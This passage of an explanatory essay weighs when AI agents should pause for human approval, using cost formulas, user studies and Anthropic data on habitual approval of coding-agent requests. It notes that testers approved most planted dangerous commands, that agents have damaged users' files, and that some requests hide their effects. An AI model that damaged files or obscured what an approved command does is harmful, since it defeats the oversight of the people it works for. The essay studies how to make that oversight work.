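where q₁ is the probability of an error in the first half, q₂ is the probability of an error in the second half if the first was correct, R is the time to redo the second half, D is the time to inspect the first half, and c is the time the pause takes. If the inequality holds, the pause saves time on average.

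Suppose a task has ten steps that take the agent 20 seconds each, the user needs 3 seconds to inspect a step, and the pause takes 10 seconds. If the agent gets each step right 90% of the time, the pause is worthwhile because it saves about 45 seconds on average. At 99%, it saves only about 6 seconds, which is less than the pause takes. Zhou and colleagues' model compares every possible set of pauses in a similar way, working backwards from the end of the task to find the fastest.

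In a test of the model's pauses, 48 people supervised simulated agents in a shopping task, an image-editing task and a cooking game. Compared with checking only at the end, the pauses cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. The pauses reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

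Six of each person's seven trials contained an error. The researchers also set the agents' accuracy so low that only about a third of runs would normally succeed. With a more reliable agent, the best schedule would have fewer pauses and save less time.

The participants were also watching the agent, so it never had to wait for someone to return. In practice, that wait can be the biggest drawback of pausing. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic notes that frequent approval requests prevent people from starting a large task with its widely used coding agent and walking away. If the agent stops just as a user leaves for half an hour, a ten-second decision delays the task by half an hour.

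Finally, the model assumes that the user notices any error when she checks. In 5 of the 40 trials with existing agents, people failed to identify an error even though the researchers had asked them to look for one. Users of deployed agents probably miss many more.

### Habitual approval in deployed agents

Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to perform individual actions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these actions are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove that people approve without reading. To test whether they do, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same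 commands.

Anthropic published these results to justify making the automatic reviewer the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than in their own projects. Some of the decline over a session could reflect differences between people, if those who clicked quickly got through more requests. But even at the early rate, roughly five out of six testers approved a dangerous command.

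Users seem to treat plans differently from commands, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may need changes more often. This rejection rate is encouraging for plan approval, though Anthropic doesn't report whether users rejected the right plans. In He and colleagues' study, participants often changed plans that were already correct.

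*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that people clicked through familiar requests because of fatigue and time pressure, so repeated approval does not necessarily mean that they trusted the agent more. A system that learned preferences from past approvals could therefore record a habit as a preference.

Others stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the agent's request gave the user too little information to judge it. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever the script contains. These reports can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong, because they leave out the runs in which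 nothing was damaged.

Product designers have mostly responded by making agents ask for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Claude Code made 84% fewer requests with a sandbox, a closed-off environment in which the agent can act freely. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed five commercial agents and found that the only alternative to repeated requests was often an automatic reviewer that users had little or no control over.

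Published descriptions of current agents mention users approving a single plan or action, not choosing between plans. Anthropic refers to Claude presenting "a plan". *Reframing LLM Agent Security* describes the coding agent Devin as asking users to approve the plan instead of each step, and Feng and colleagues describe Google's Deep Research as rewriting its plan after feedback. These descriptions don't rule out that some product offers a choice of plans. The reviewers also found that most requests in deployed agents show one raw command on a single line, so the user learns little about its effects and nothing about alternatives.

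### A reversible task and an irreversible one

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting an agent's actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do. Suppose the teacher asks her agent to draft a timetable for the trip and to buy $800 of non-refundable tickets. A pause before either action is worthwhile if

p × d × L > c,

where p is the probability that the action is wrong, d is the probability that she notices at the pause, L is the extra loss if she finds out only afterwards, and c is the cost of the pause. The numbers below are invented, apart from one detection rate, and value her time at $30 an hour.

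The timetable has a one in five chance of needing changes. Making them afterwards takes the user two minutes longer than making them at a pause, and that extra time costs $1. Even if she notices every problem, a one-minute pause saves 20 cents on average and costs 50 cents. The agent should therefore finish the timetable, keep the earlier version of the document and let her review the result. If the agent had to work for several hours, an early pause might be worthwhile, because a mistake at the start could waste the rest of the run.

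For the tickets, suppose there is a 5% chance that the agent chose the wrong date and the school would lose all $800. If she notices three-quarters of such mistakes, a two-minute pause costs $1 and saves $30 on average. If she notices only 13.6%, like the testers in Anthropic's study, it saves about $5.40. The pause is still worth having, but she would miss six out of seven mistakes.

An agent buying aquarium tickets should search without interrupting the user, then ask for approval once, just before it pays. Approving the plan at the start would not be enough, because the agent would not yet have found the dates and prices. The request should show the date, the number of tickets, the total and the fact that the aquarium gives no refunds. It should also state that the agent has assumed the children are residents, and give the price if they are not.

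Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who follows a similar division. He lets the agent write all his code without asking for approval, but switches back to interactive mode when its work affects other teams. Zhou and colleagues suggest studying checks that are mandatory before high-stakes actions, even when the agent seems accurate.

The agent could also look for a way to make the purchase reversible. Refundable tickets that cost $20 more would be worth buying if the teacher would notice only 13.6% of mistakes at the pause, because the mistakes she missed would cost about $35 on average. They would not be worth the extra $20 if she would notice three-quarters of mistakes, because the rest would cost only $10 on average. This assumes that she would discover any remaining mistake in time to get a refund.
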